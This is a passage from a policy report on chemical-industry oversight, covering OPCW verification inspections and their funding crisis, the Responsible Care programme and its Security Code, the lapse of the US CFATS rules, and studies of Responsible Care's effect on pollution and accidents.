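The treaty has several protections for the kind of process secrets that worried Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, starting with the declaration itself. OCPFs report their production in broad ranges and don't have to name their products, so a competitor who obtained the form would learn very little from it.

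During a visit, companies rely on managed access. The site can:

- take sensitive papers out of offices and cover displays, stocks and equipment
- log off computers and turn off instruments that show process data
- limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals and their breakdown products are present
- ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or rooms instead of seeing all of them
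- in exceptional cases, let only one inspector into a particular area

At a plant like Johnson's, the operators could cover the temperature and pressure displays and put away the batch sheets, but the inspectors would still see what kind of reactor it was and where its pipes went. Under the treaty, a host that withholds access must also make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way, for example by emptying a covered vessel and showing them the inside.

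A facility agreement settles many of these matters in advance, including how inspectors will handle samples. Schedule 2 sites normally get one after their first inspection unless both parties agree it is unnecessary. OCPFs get one only if the host country asks, the arrangement that Reinsch, the Commerce Department official, offered Dixie at the Senate hearing. An escort also helps. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention instructs its escort officers to protect the facility's confidential information and to clear up doubts that arise during the visit, though these duties could occasionally conflict.

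The last protection applies to information after the team has left. The inspectors must take away as little confidential information as they can, and OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them during their employment and for five years afterwards. The OPCW classifies what it receives and shows it only to staff who need it. A Confidentiality Commission handles disputes between the OPCW and member states about leaks. In the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), its Deputy Director-General described the confidentiality policy as essential because the verification measures are intrusive.

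These rules would be of limited help to a company that had lost a secret. The treaty exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so the company would have to identify the person responsible and hope that the Director-General waived that person's immunity. The leak would also be hard to prove, because a competitor that suddenly improves its process could have learned how in many ways.

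The OPCW's computers are a further risk, one the Senate witnesses of 1997 hardly discussed. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). One was part of an advanced malware campaign of a kind that could give an attacker access to confidential information. Breaking into the network might be easier for a spy than getting a job as an inspector, but it would yield few chemical recipes, because the network holds mostly ranges, site details and reports limited to compliance.

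### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, and a government with a secret programme would not declare it. The negotiators therefore created challenge inspections, which let one member state demand an inspection of another at any site. The accused state has no right to refuse.

The accused state receives as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. During those 12 hours, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead. The team and its hosts then negotiate the perimeter of the area, and the team can monitor traffic leaving it during the negotiation. The hosts must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, and the managed access rules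 apply throughout.

These rules are a compromise between the inspectors' need for surprise and the site's need to protect its secrets. In four and a half days, someone could drive a truckload of munitions off the site if the truck got past the monitors at the exits, but there would be little time to dismantle a production line and remove every chemical trace of it.

The United States has partly exempted itself from the rule against refusing inspections. The 1998 law that implements the Convention lets the President deny an inspection that may threaten national security. If other governments gave themselves the same power, a country with something to hide could use it to keep inspectors out.

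No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. One likely reason is that a request is a public accusation. The accusing state would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim that they had cleared it. A government that is confident in its intelligence can act on it in other ways, such as by imposing sanctions, without taking that risk.

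Members have chosen milder steps than a challenge inspection. In July 2025, Benin, Chad and Mauritania, with support from Guinea-Bissau, asked Sudan to answer allegations that chemical weapons had been used in its civil war. They relied on a clarification provision in the same treaty article as challenge inspections, and the governments then began a dialogue. By March 2026 the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more, and Fernando Arias, then its Director-General, reminded members that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

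A recent episode in Syria suggests that delaying an inspection can lead to the loss of evidence, even when the government is cooperating. In August 2025, OPCW staff learned of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo that might have counted as chemical weapons. They asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place and postponed their visit because the area was unsafe. When they arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, and opened an investigation. At the scrapyard, inspectors found only components that might have come from the cylinders.

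### The number of inspections and what they cost

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2025, in 39 countries. Eleven were at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at OCPFs. The OPCW plans to increase inspections to 241 a year by 2027, returning to the target that member states set in 2014 and that it abandoned during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

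The pandemic sharply cut the number of inspections. India received 7 in 2020 and 10 in 2021, then 22 in each of the next two years. By June 2024 it had received 383 since the treaty took effect, 217 of them at OCPFs. Worldwide, the OPCW has carried out more than 4,000 industry inspections since 1997.

OCPFs receive about two-thirds of the visits, but a smaller share of them is inspected each year than of any other type of plant. Member states declare between 4,000 and 5,000 OCPFs, so 130 inspections a year reach about 3 percent of them. Visiting every site once at that rate would take more than 30 years. Inspections of OCPFs began only in 2000, and some sites have had more than one, so a large share have never been inspected. An exact share would be difficult to interpret because the list changes every year as plants open, close or cross a threshold.

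For most firms the main burden is paperwork. The US government has estimated that a declaration takes a company about 12 hours for Schedule 2 chemicals, 5 hours for an OCPF and 2.5 hours for Schedule 3 chemicals. These averages don't include the time a small firm may spend finding out whether the rules apply to it, which Kevin Kearns complained about at the Senate hearing.

An inspection costs more. The OPCW pays its own inspectors, but the company has to prepare a briefing, assemble records, cover equipment, supply escorts and perhaps hire a lawyer or interrupt production. The witnesses at the 1997 Senate hearing could only guess at the total, because none of them had yet been through a routine inspection under the treaty. Johnson's figure of up to $50,000 is the most useful, because he ran a plant of the kind the rules cover. With a 3 percent chance of a visit each year, $50,000 averages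 out to about $1,500 a year, though an inspected firm pays all of it at once.

### Whether a careful cheat could pass

The main criticism of the system is that inspectors visit too few plants. If an OCPF has a 3 percent chance of inspection each year, it has only about a one in four chance of being visited in ten years. A government that used such a plant to make nerve agent for a few months would probably never meet an inspector there.

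If inspectors came, the plant would have had five days to flush its equipment and tidy its records, and the team would have one day to inspect it. The mock inspections that Ray McGuire described to the Senate suggest that cleaning would not be enough to hide production, since inspectors detected a batch at least three weeks after production ended. But they did so by analysing samples, which real inspectors rarely take, so lingering traces offer less protection than the mock inspections suggest.

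Inspectors who did take samples could still miss a new poison, because their instruments search only for listed chemicals and their breakdown products. This limit protects trade secrets. The Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union developed in secret, were added to Schedule 1 only in 2020, two years after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. The general-purpose criterion had always banned their use as weapons, but before 2020 inspectors had no listed entry to check samples against.

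Some gaps lie outside the inspection rules. In November 2025, 131 member states had comprehensive laws implementing the treaty, and the other 62 had partial laws or none. A company in one of those 62 countries may have no legal duty to declare its plants, and undeclared plants are left out of the random selection for inspection. Arias also told members that new technology is making fentanyl and other dangerous synthetic opioids faster, easier and cheaper to produce, which he called a threat to the verification system. The OPCW also cannot routinely check stocks of riot control agents. Its laboratories have confirmed one of these agents, CS, in samples from the battlefield in Ukraine, and using it on a battlefield would break the treaty.

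Defenders of the system reply that routine inspections are meant to make the civilian chemical industry a poor place to hide a weapons programme, not to catch every cheat. A government that used a declared plant for weapons would need false purchase records, production logs and sales invoices that agreed with one another and with other countries' trade figures. It would also have to trust the plant's staff to keep quiet, and it could not know which year the inspectors would come. Even a small chance of a visit may deter a government with a lot to lose from discovery.

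A determined government would then build a separate, undeclared plant. That costs more, and it gives foreign intelligence services something to find, because a hidden plant has no ordinary business to explain its deliveries and security fence. Challenge inspections were supposed to deal with such plants, but in nearly three decades no state has requested one. The reply is therefore convincing about declared industry but much less so about secret state programmes such as Syria's.

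A manager at a private company who diverted chemicals without the government's knowledge would have to deceive the national regulator, the company's own accountants and possibly its customers, as well as the OPCW. The regular reporting that the treaty requires of governments may do more to stop this kind of cheating than inspections do, but nobody can measure how many diversions it has prevented.

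### The shortage of money and its effect on inspections

In March 2026 Arias warned that the OPCW might not be able to complete its industry inspections for the year. He blamed worsening security around the world, rising travel costs and restrictions on its work in several member states. The OPCW was also running short of money, but training continued. Between October and March, 53 inspectors took at least one course, and in June the OPCW held inspection training with Malaysia.

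Member states owe their dues at the start of the year, and most pay late. The OPCW has a reserve to cover the gap, but even a full reserve would last only about five weeks. In October 2025, late payments, including some from major contributors, forced the OPCW to spend the entire reserve. Money that arrived at the end of that month covered the OPCW's expenses until the new year.

The problem was worse in 2026 because the United States, the largest contributor, had not paid the $17 million it owed for the year, about a fifth of the budget it had voted for. In September, Koblentz and 18 other specialists wrote to Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, to ask him to pay. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) includes the full letter, which cited a July warning from the OPCW's financial advisers that the organisation might have to cancel or postpone routine work, including inspections, from the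 middle of August.

Andrea Stricker and Koblentz wrote in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat* that the United States had paid only about 20 percent of what it owed by 19 November. By then the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, had told members that the reserve was empty again. Stricker and Koblentz were campaigning for payment, but Dallafior's figures support them. On 23 November she told member states that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget of 83 million euros, according to Deutsch (2026), *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The unpaid American dues would account for roughly three-fifths of that gap, so other members were also behind.

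Dallafior told her staff that the OPCW would pause its operational activities in December to take stock, and that the work at risk included the destruction of munitions in Syria. *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported her further warning that operations might stop on 1 January. During a stoppage, companies would still have to file their declarations, but OPCW inspectors would not come to check them.

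## Responsible Care and its Security Code

Chemical firms use the voluntary Responsible Care programme to prevent leaks, tell neighbours what their plants store, and keep thieves out. National laws also cover much of this, but OPCW inspectors do not check any of it.

### The Canadian origins

In the early 1980s Dow Canada, a subsidiary of the American company Dow, measured what people thought of it at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres saw Dow differently from the chemical industry, while those further away saw the two alike. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, Dow's president, David Buzzelli, concluded that however well Dow ran its own plants, most of the public would judge it by what other companies did.

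The industry's image was poor and getting worse. An accident at a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, made headlines around the world in the 1970s, and then buried chemical waste was discovered at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State. Jean Bélanger, who became president of the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association in 1979, complained that if a paint company made a mistake, the newspapers would blame chemicals and "we will all be tarred by the same brush". His association's members made almost all of Canada's chemicals, so it was the obvious body to organise a response.

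Its first attempt, in 1979, was a non-binding, one-page statement of good intentions. A dozen companies signed it publicly in 1983. When the association asked the rest to sign, several balked, partly because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge might use the statement to decide how careful the company should have been. Some also worried that competitors who agreed on common rules might be breaking competition law. The association twice asked the federal Competition Bureau about this and received a favourable opinion each time.

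Two events in 1984 overcame the reluctance. One was an opinion poll that revealed wide public distrust of the industry. The other was the disaster at Bhopal in India, where gas escaped from a pesticide plant run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study meant to draw lessons for AI standards, cites estimates of the deaths that range from 3,000 to 16,000. That year the Canadian association made commitment to the statement a condition of membership and asked members to audit the safety of their plants. The federal government was reviewing its law on toxic substances, and the companies hoped that acting first would spare them stricter rules.

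The association then set up six task forces of company experts to turn the statement into codes of practice. The task forces took their drafts to an advisory panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, and the drafts went through six or seven versions on average. The codes cover community relations, research, manufacturing, transport, distribution and hazardous waste, and contain 152 requirements, which new members have three years to meet. Under the community code, for example, a plant must tell its neighbours about the hazards it poses and fit its emergency plan into the town's.

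### The American version and its self-ratings

American companies had the same problem. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1985, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, showed that accidents like the one in Bhopal could also happen in rich countries. When the CMA surveyed its members in mid-1987, nearly all of them named the industry's bad image as their first or second biggest problem.

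The CMA's board adopted Responsible Care in September 1988 and made it a condition of membership in 1989, as Nash recounts in *Industry Codes of Practice*, a study of such programmes in several American industries. Chief executives toured the country to win over other companies, and more than 200 people from the industry worked on the codes. The association prepared the public launch much as a company would a new product's, using polls and focus groups. These showed that a "commitment to improve performance" was the strongest message available, and the association's 1990 advertising campaign emphasised that phrase.

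The American codes rarely told a company how well it had to perform. The distribution code, for instance, required measures to reduce the risk of accidents that were "appropriate to the risk level", and each company decided for itself what was appropriate. Once a year, members rated their own progress on a six-point scale:

1. no action
2. evaluating existing practices
3. developing plans
4. carrying out plans
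5. practices in place
6. reassessing practices

The scale measured whether a practice existed, so a company with a written procedure for unloading tankers could give itself a 5 even if it often had spills. A company could also stay at 2 for years, because the CMA at first set no deadline and encouraged members to go at their own pace. Only the consultant who added up the results for the whole membership knew each company's score.

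The board tightened this in 1996. It gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and it let one of its committees see the names of the companies that were lagging. Board members and staff then urged those companies to do more. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of their performance and share the ranking with the whole membership, but not with the public.

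### Peer review and outside certification

Self-ratings were unlikely to persuade a sceptical public, so the CMA also offered its members a review by outsiders and managers from other chemical companies. Nash dates this option to 1994 and von Knebel to 1996. A consulting firm, Verrico Associates, assembled each team, which had to include someone from the local community. The team asked panels of managers set questions, such as how the company assessed the risk of its existing products. It also walked around the plant, interviewed employees at random and talked to neighbours, suppliers and distributors.

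The reviewers checked whether a company had a working management system but did not assess its results. For example, they would confirm that the company had a documented plan for a transport accident without judging whether the plan was good. The company owned the final report and decided who could read it. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000.

In Responsible Care's early years, laws required about 13 percent of what the programme did. By 2000 they required about 75 percent, so the programme could no longer credibly claim to go far beyond the law. Large customers were also asking for more. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their main suppliers would need certification under ISO 14001, a general international standard for environmental management. Ford doubted that the chemical industry's own reviews were an adequate substitute.

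In 2003 the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council (ACC), decided that outside auditors would have to certify every member within two years. A company that failed to get certified could lose its membership. Audits began in 2004 and covered both head offices and a sample of plants. Companies with 26 to 40 sites had to open at least six to the auditors, and those with more than 40 had to open at least eight, so they could leave most of their sites out of a round of audits. Members also hired their own auditors, who had a commercial reason not to be too severe.

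### Whether anyone was expelled

The ACC said it had never expelled a member, though some companies reportedly resigned under pressure to improve. Von Knebel found no expulsions for non-compliance by the early 2000s and notes that this could mean either that the programme lacked effective enforcement or that every member complied. Full compliance is hard to reconcile with the board's 1996 request for a list of lagging companies.

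By 1998 the Canadian association had used the sanction only once, when it asked a company to leave for neglecting its duties to consult the public. It relied more on embarrassment. Chief executives met every quarter in regional groups to report on their progress, and Brian Wastle, who ran the programme, thought few of them could bear to tell their peers they had failed. Since 1994 Canadian members have also had to accept reviews by a team that includes industry experts, a member of the advisory panel and a local resident. The association later required these reviews every three years.

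Breaking the law did not automatically lead to expulsion either. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member, received the largest penalty Canada had ever imposed under its federal environmental laws. The association's policy was to treat a violation as a "red flag" and judge each case separately. Its officials admitted that this was a dilemma. Keeping a serious offender makes the programme look weak, but the public still sees an expelled company as part of the industry, and the association can no longer put pressure on it.

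The association of American chemical distributors, which buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, was much more willing to expel companies. It launched its own code in 1991 and suspended several members that missed the first deadline for self-assessment. In 1995 it expelled three companies for refusing to send their policies to an outside verifier. After 1998 it expelled nine more for refusing site audits, though it never published their names.

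Nash attributes the difference to how much membership was worth to the companies. Responsible Care obliged manufacturers to check their distributors, so a distributor without credible credentials might lose its suppliers. Chemical manufacturers did not put comparable pressure on one another. A firm expelled from the ACC would have lost its say in the association and some reputation, and the ACC would have lost the firm's dues.

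### The Global Charter and the national programmes

Chemical associations in 45 countries had adopted some version of Responsible Care by 2000, and nearly 70 countries now have one. The ICCA, the worldwide body of national associations, set out common commitments in a Global Charter, which von Knebel dates to 2004. The national associations still write the detailed rules and decide how to enforce them.

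Those rules vary widely between countries. Moffet and colleagues noted that many countries' associations did not make Responsible Care a condition of membership, and that many programmes in developing countries had no audits. In Europe, Cefic promotes the programme and tries to keep it consistent, while each national federation runs its own version.

Even the strongest programmes emphasised different things. In the late 1990s the CMA began requiring each member to set at least one performance goal and report its progress publicly. The Canadian association had no such rule, but it demanded more openness to local residents, and its members reported their releases of 599 substances in 1999. The British and French associations measured performance with an index that the French company Rhône-Poulenc had devised. A multinational company can truthfully say that it follows Responsible Care everywhere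 while facing compulsory audits in only some countries.

### The Security Code

The first Responsible Care codes dealt mainly with accidents and pollution. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the ACC also had to consider deliberate attacks on chemical plants. Mohamed Atta, one of the hijackers, had reportedly visited chemical plants, and a 2002 study by the US Army Surgeon General estimated that a successful attack on one could put up to 2.4 million people at risk. The ACC's board adopted the Security Code in 2002 and made it mandatory for every member.

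The Code had 13 management practices, ranging from leadership commitment and staff training to computer security and audits. (The American Chemistry Council cut them to ten in 2021.) The most important formed a sequence, which the Council's *Implementation Guide for Responsible Care® Security Code of Management Practices* (2002) sets out. A company scored its sites, put them into four tiers, assessed their weak points, installed security measures, and invited outsiders to check that it had done so.

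**Scoring.** The score built on rules of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator, which already required sites with large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to plan for accidental releases. For each process under the stricter levels of those rules, managers imagined the worst attack and gave it three marks from 1 to 4:

- *Difficulty*, where a high mark means an easy attack. An attack that needed a trained group and several breaches of security got a 1. One that a single person could carry out with ordinary equipment, such as a rifle fired from outside the fence, got a 4.
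- *Severity*, which depended on how many people lived within range. For a toxic chemical, 1 meant up to 1,000 people and 4 meant 100,000 or more. For a flammable one, the thresholds were ten times lower.
- *Attractiveness* to terrorists. An attack that would cause only limited local concern got a 1. A site next to a famous landmark, or one whose loss could hurt the national economy, got a 4.

The score for a process was the sum of the three marks, so it ran from 3 to 12. The site as a whole took the score of its worst process. The guide works through a site with four:

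| Process | Difficulty | Severity | Attractiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank of a flammable chemical in an unsecured area | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Sphere of a toxic chemical in a highly secured area | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Tank of a highly toxic chemical | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Highly toxic chemical that reacts and escapes if water gets in | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The site scored 11, which put it in Tier 1, the highest tier. Averaging its four processes would have given 8.25 and hidden that one person with a water hose could endanger 100,000 people.

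Suppose the company then secured the fourth process so well that an attacker would need a small group, explosives or similar equipment, and a way into a restricted area. The difficulty mark would fall from 4 to 2 and the site's score from 11 to 9, which von Knebel places in Tier 2. The severity mark would stay at 4, because better security doesn't change how many people live nearby. The company could lower that mark only by storing less of the chemical or replacing it with a safer one. The Code asked companies to consider such changes but did not require companies to make them.

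Sites with no process under the stricter EPA rules went into Tier 4, the lowest tier, by default. This was a weakness, because the EPA's rules concern chemicals that can poison or burn the neighbours if they escape, and a thief may want different ones. A warehouse that held only thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard agent, could have ended up in Tier 4. The ACC therefore told members to re-examine their Tier 4 sites by September 2002 and to consider moving up any that held materials useful for weapons. As a guide, it supplied the Convention's Schedules and an FBI list of chemicals of concern, which included thiodiglycol. Each company still decided for itself whether to move a site.

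A site's deadlines depended on its tier. Tier 1 sites had to assess their vulnerabilities by the end of 2002 and install their security measures by the end of 2003. Tier 2 sites had six months longer for each step, and Tier 3 and 4 sites had a year longer.

For the vulnerability assessment, a team from different parts of the company worked out what an intruder or a disloyal employee might do at the site, such as stealing a chemical, releasing it or contaminating a product. It then looked for weak points that would make this possible, including gaps in a neighbouring company's fence. Members could use a method from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, or one from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineering body. They could also use their own method if the Center judged it equivalent. Tier 4 sites did a simpler assessment.

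Each company chose its own security measures, which could be fences, cameras and guards, changes to the production process, or new checks on the transport firms that carried its products.

Companies in the top three tiers then invited credible outsiders, such as firefighters, police officers, insurance auditors or government officials, to confirm that the physical security measures were in place. The check was due three months after the measures. (The guide's date for Tier 1 is evidently a misprint, since it falls before the measures were due.) The outsiders confirmed only that the company had done what it promised, so a weak plan would pass if the company carried it out in full. Tier 4 sites needed no outside check because an attack on them was not expected to hurt anyone off site.

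Members of the American Chemistry Council (ACC) have spent more than $27 billion on site security since September 2001, according to the council's *Responsible Care® Safety and Security By The Numbers* (2025). The figure is the council's own, and it doesn't show whether the sites became safer. Companies also gained some legal protection when the Department of Homeland Security recognised the Code under a law that limits firms' liability after a terrorist attack.

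### The federal chemical facility standards

The ACC asked for federal regulation of security, although critics had long accused the chemical associations of using Responsible Care as an argument against regulation. In *Pillars Of Security*, an Industry Today article about its own record, the ACC dated its campaign for a federal law to February 2003. Congress passed one at the end of 2006, and in April 2007 the Department of Homeland Security issued the rules, known as the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS).

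The department took a good deal from the industry's Code. Under both systems, a site went into one of four tiers, carried out a "security vulnerability assessment" (the rules even kept the name), and wrote and carried out a plan whose strictness depended on the risk. Both also covered computer security, training and regular reassessment. But CFATS put the government in charge of the decisions that the Code had left to companies:

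| | Security Code | CFATS |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to follow it | ACC members | Any site that the government judged high-risk |
| Who decided the tier | The company | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Security measures | The company's choice, based on its assessment | The company's choice, if it met 18 federal standards |
| Who checked | Outsiders invited by the company | Federal inspectors, about every two years |
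| Penalty for failure | Possible loss of membership | Federal enforcement orders |

The Code's tiers also meant something different from those of CFATS. Tier 4 of the Code was for sites that posed no expected danger outside the fence. All four CFATS tiers were for sites that the government had already found to be high-risk, so even a Tier 4 site needed an approved security plan (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). Of about 45,000 American sites that handled hazardous chemicals in 2023, only about 3,200 were in CFATS. Sites entered the programme by reporting their holdings of listed chemicals, and most of the list came from the EPA.

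CFATS also let companies submit the names of employees and unescorted visitors for the government to check against its terrorist watchlist. No trade association could offer this check, because private firms are not allowed to see the list.

### The lapse of CFATS and the campaign to renew it

Congress had always authorized CFATS for limited periods. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two more years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the bill in the Senate two days before the deadline, and the programme expired on 28 July.

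Paul argued that CFATS burdened businesses, kept small competitors out of the market and duplicated the work of other agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave the last point some support in 2021. It found that six of the eight other chemical security programmes it compared with CFATS had overlapping requirements for some sites. But it also found that the law exempted certain sites and left possible gaps. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported Paul's prediction that "nobody will notice" the programme's end. Mark Green, the Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, had asked for a study of what ending CFATS would do, and said he guessed they would find out from the lapse instead.

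The regulated companies were among the programme's strongest defenders. The chemical distributors' association had warned of the deadline for months, according to PCI Magazine's *NACD Issues Statement on Senate Failure to Reauthorize CFATS Program*, and complained that sites would now have to manage security threats on their own. Other chemical associations have pressed Congress to restore the rules. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman from New York, drafted an amendment to a homeland security spending bill that would set aside $70 million to run the programme until September 2026.

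The campaign had not succeeded by the autumn of 2026. GAO's *Chemical Security*, a report sent to Garbarino in September, found that the programme's authority was still expired. The government can no longer require companies to report their chemicals, carry out security plans or admit inspectors. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that ran CFATS, still offers voluntary help. But its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, and it has stopped most of its free on-site assessments.

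GAO interviewed three trade associations and six chemical companies, and all of them named the loss of watchlist checks as the biggest problem. The programme was checking about 500,000 people when it ended, and over its lifetime it found only 13 on the watchlist. Being listed does not prove that someone is a terrorist, but one insider at a high-risk plant could do enormous harm. The checks cost the government only about $500,000 a year.

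Companies also told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. One company described an illegal campfire that had spread to its perimeter fence. Its CISA contact had brought together the police, the fire service and the railway that owned the land next door, and the company said it would not have known how to do so itself.

GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary watchlist checks, and ask Congress for new powers if it needed them. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation in August 2026, pointing out that the legal framework for the old programme no longer existed. GAO replied that companies cannot close the gap themselves.

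Nobody has measured whether American chemical plants have become less secure since 2023. CISA has not formally assessed the effects, and the old inspection data are no longer in a form that auditors can use. Companies did notice, contrary to Paul's prediction, but their testimony comes from a small group that had campaigned for the programme. The Security Code still binds ACC members, but it does not cover companies outside the association, and members cannot use it to check whether a new employee is on the watchlist.

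### The industry's work with the OPCW

The Security Code also spread to Europe, where Cefic adopted a shorter version with seven elements in 2010. The OPCW's website carries Cefic's *Responsible Care Security Code Guidance and Best Practice*, which tells companies to consider theft, sabotage and espionage at their laboratories and computer rooms as well as their plants. Such security helps the OPCW because a well-guarded stock of a Schedule 2 chemical is harder to divert to a weapon.

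The OPCW and the industry also discuss such matters in standing bodies. In 2015 they created the Chemical Industry Coordination Group, where OPCW staff and representatives of the chemical associations talk about how the treaty's rules work in practice. The Joint Steering Committee guides the joint work of the OPCW and the ICCA, including workshops on Responsible Care. These bodies give the industry regular access to the people who run the inspections, but they do not give it a vote.

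The Indian Chemical Council, a national industry association, runs India's Responsible Care programme and helps companies file their declarations under the Convention, which matters because OPCW inspectors visit India so often. Its Nicer Globe scheme tracks trucks that carry hazardous chemicals and helps organise the response to any accidents involving them. In November 2024 the council became the first chemical industry body to receive the OPCW–The Hague Award, which the OPCW set up with the money from its Nobel Peace Prize.

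## Whether Responsible Care changed what firms do

American chemical plants cut their emissions, weighted by toxicity, by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. Responsible Care began early in that period, and the American Chemistry Council presents the industry's long decline in releases as evidence of "dramatic improvement". But most chemical firms never joined the programme, and their emissions fell too. Researchers therefore have to compare members with similar firms outside the programme to find out whether Responsible Care made a difference.

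Most studies of Responsible Care use the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register that the EPA has kept since 1987. Plants with at least ten full-time employees must report their releases of a listed chemical if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds.

### Which firms joined

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) covers 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990. Members were larger than other firms, concentrated more on chemicals and were better known, as measured by asking business students which companies they recognised. They also polluted more than other firms of their size in the same line of business, and they tended to work in the more polluting lines.

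It is difficult to compare members of Responsible Care fairly with other firms, because the two groups may have differed before the programme had any effect. A later difference in pollution may then come from the kind of firm that joins. This selection bias could work in either direction. A company with old equipment that is expensive to clean up might join for the advice or the good publicity, and its slow progress would make Responsible Care look less effective than it is. A company that had already decided to install better filters might join because the commitments would cost it nothing extra, and the programme would get credit for the filters.

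### Members' pollution

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the EPA's thresholds for reporting accidental spills. The threshold is one pound for arsenic, which is highly toxic, and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, which is fairly mild, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated each plant's normal emissions for the year from its size and product type, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

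Between 1990 and 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. The difference was small but statistically significant. To deal with selection bias, King and Lenox also ran a fixed-effects model, which essentially compares each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, so that lasting differences between firms, such as old equipment, don't affect the result. In this model the gap was no longer significant, but few firms joined or left in those years, so the model had little data to work with. The two researchers were fairly confident that Responsible Care had not sped up its members' progress, but much less sure that it had slowed it.

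After the programme began, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, thought these results left the matter open. They objected that few firms had switched, and that King and Lenox had used unreliable production figures to estimate the size of plants in earlier years. Plants report their output as a ratio to the previous year's, so a plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent should enter 0.8, but might enter 8 or 80.

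Their own method uses an instrumental variable, something that makes a firm more likely to join but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose Dow has to clean up a plant in New Jersey because of local pressure. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, since it is already doing part of what the programme requires. If it joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, although the pressure in New Jersey did not directly cut pollution in Louisiana. By focusing on differences in membership that come from outside pressures like this one, the researchers can separate the effect of the programme from the effect of being the kind of firm that joins.

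A 2013 study covered 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms, from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution fell by about 4 percent a year across all the plants, so the gap equals roughly four years of reductions.

The size of that gap is uncertain. In an earlier draft, with 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked at pollution per employee and mostly found no difference between members and non-members, though in several versions of the model members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher. The method also fails if a company develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then uses it in Louisiana. The researchers ran statistical tests of the assumption that this does not happen, but such tests cannot rule it out. Still, neither version of the study found that members had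 done better on average.

Simple averages give the opposite impression. According to the draft, air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants in the 1990s and by only 2.6 percent at other plants. This is probably partly because members started out dirtier. King and Lenox found that firms with poor scores tended to improve fastest in the following year, perhaps because they had not yet made the cheap and easy changes. A trade association could truthfully publish the 11.8 percent figure, but it would be weak evidence of what the programme achieved.

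### Members' accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*. They combined the emissions register with accident records from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Their data covered 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and included 304 such accidents.

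Members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for other firms. But members also ran more hazardous plants, so the researchers again needed an instrument. They used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants, which federal law required it to cut anyway. A firm with a large share would find the programme's pollution rules cheap to follow. The equipment that cuts these pollutants burns or absorbs fumes before they leave the plant, and does little to prevent falls or burst reactors.

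The table gives their estimates of how many accidents members' plants would have had without the programme and how many they had with it.

| Accidents a year per 100 member plants | Without Responsible Care | With Responsible Care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
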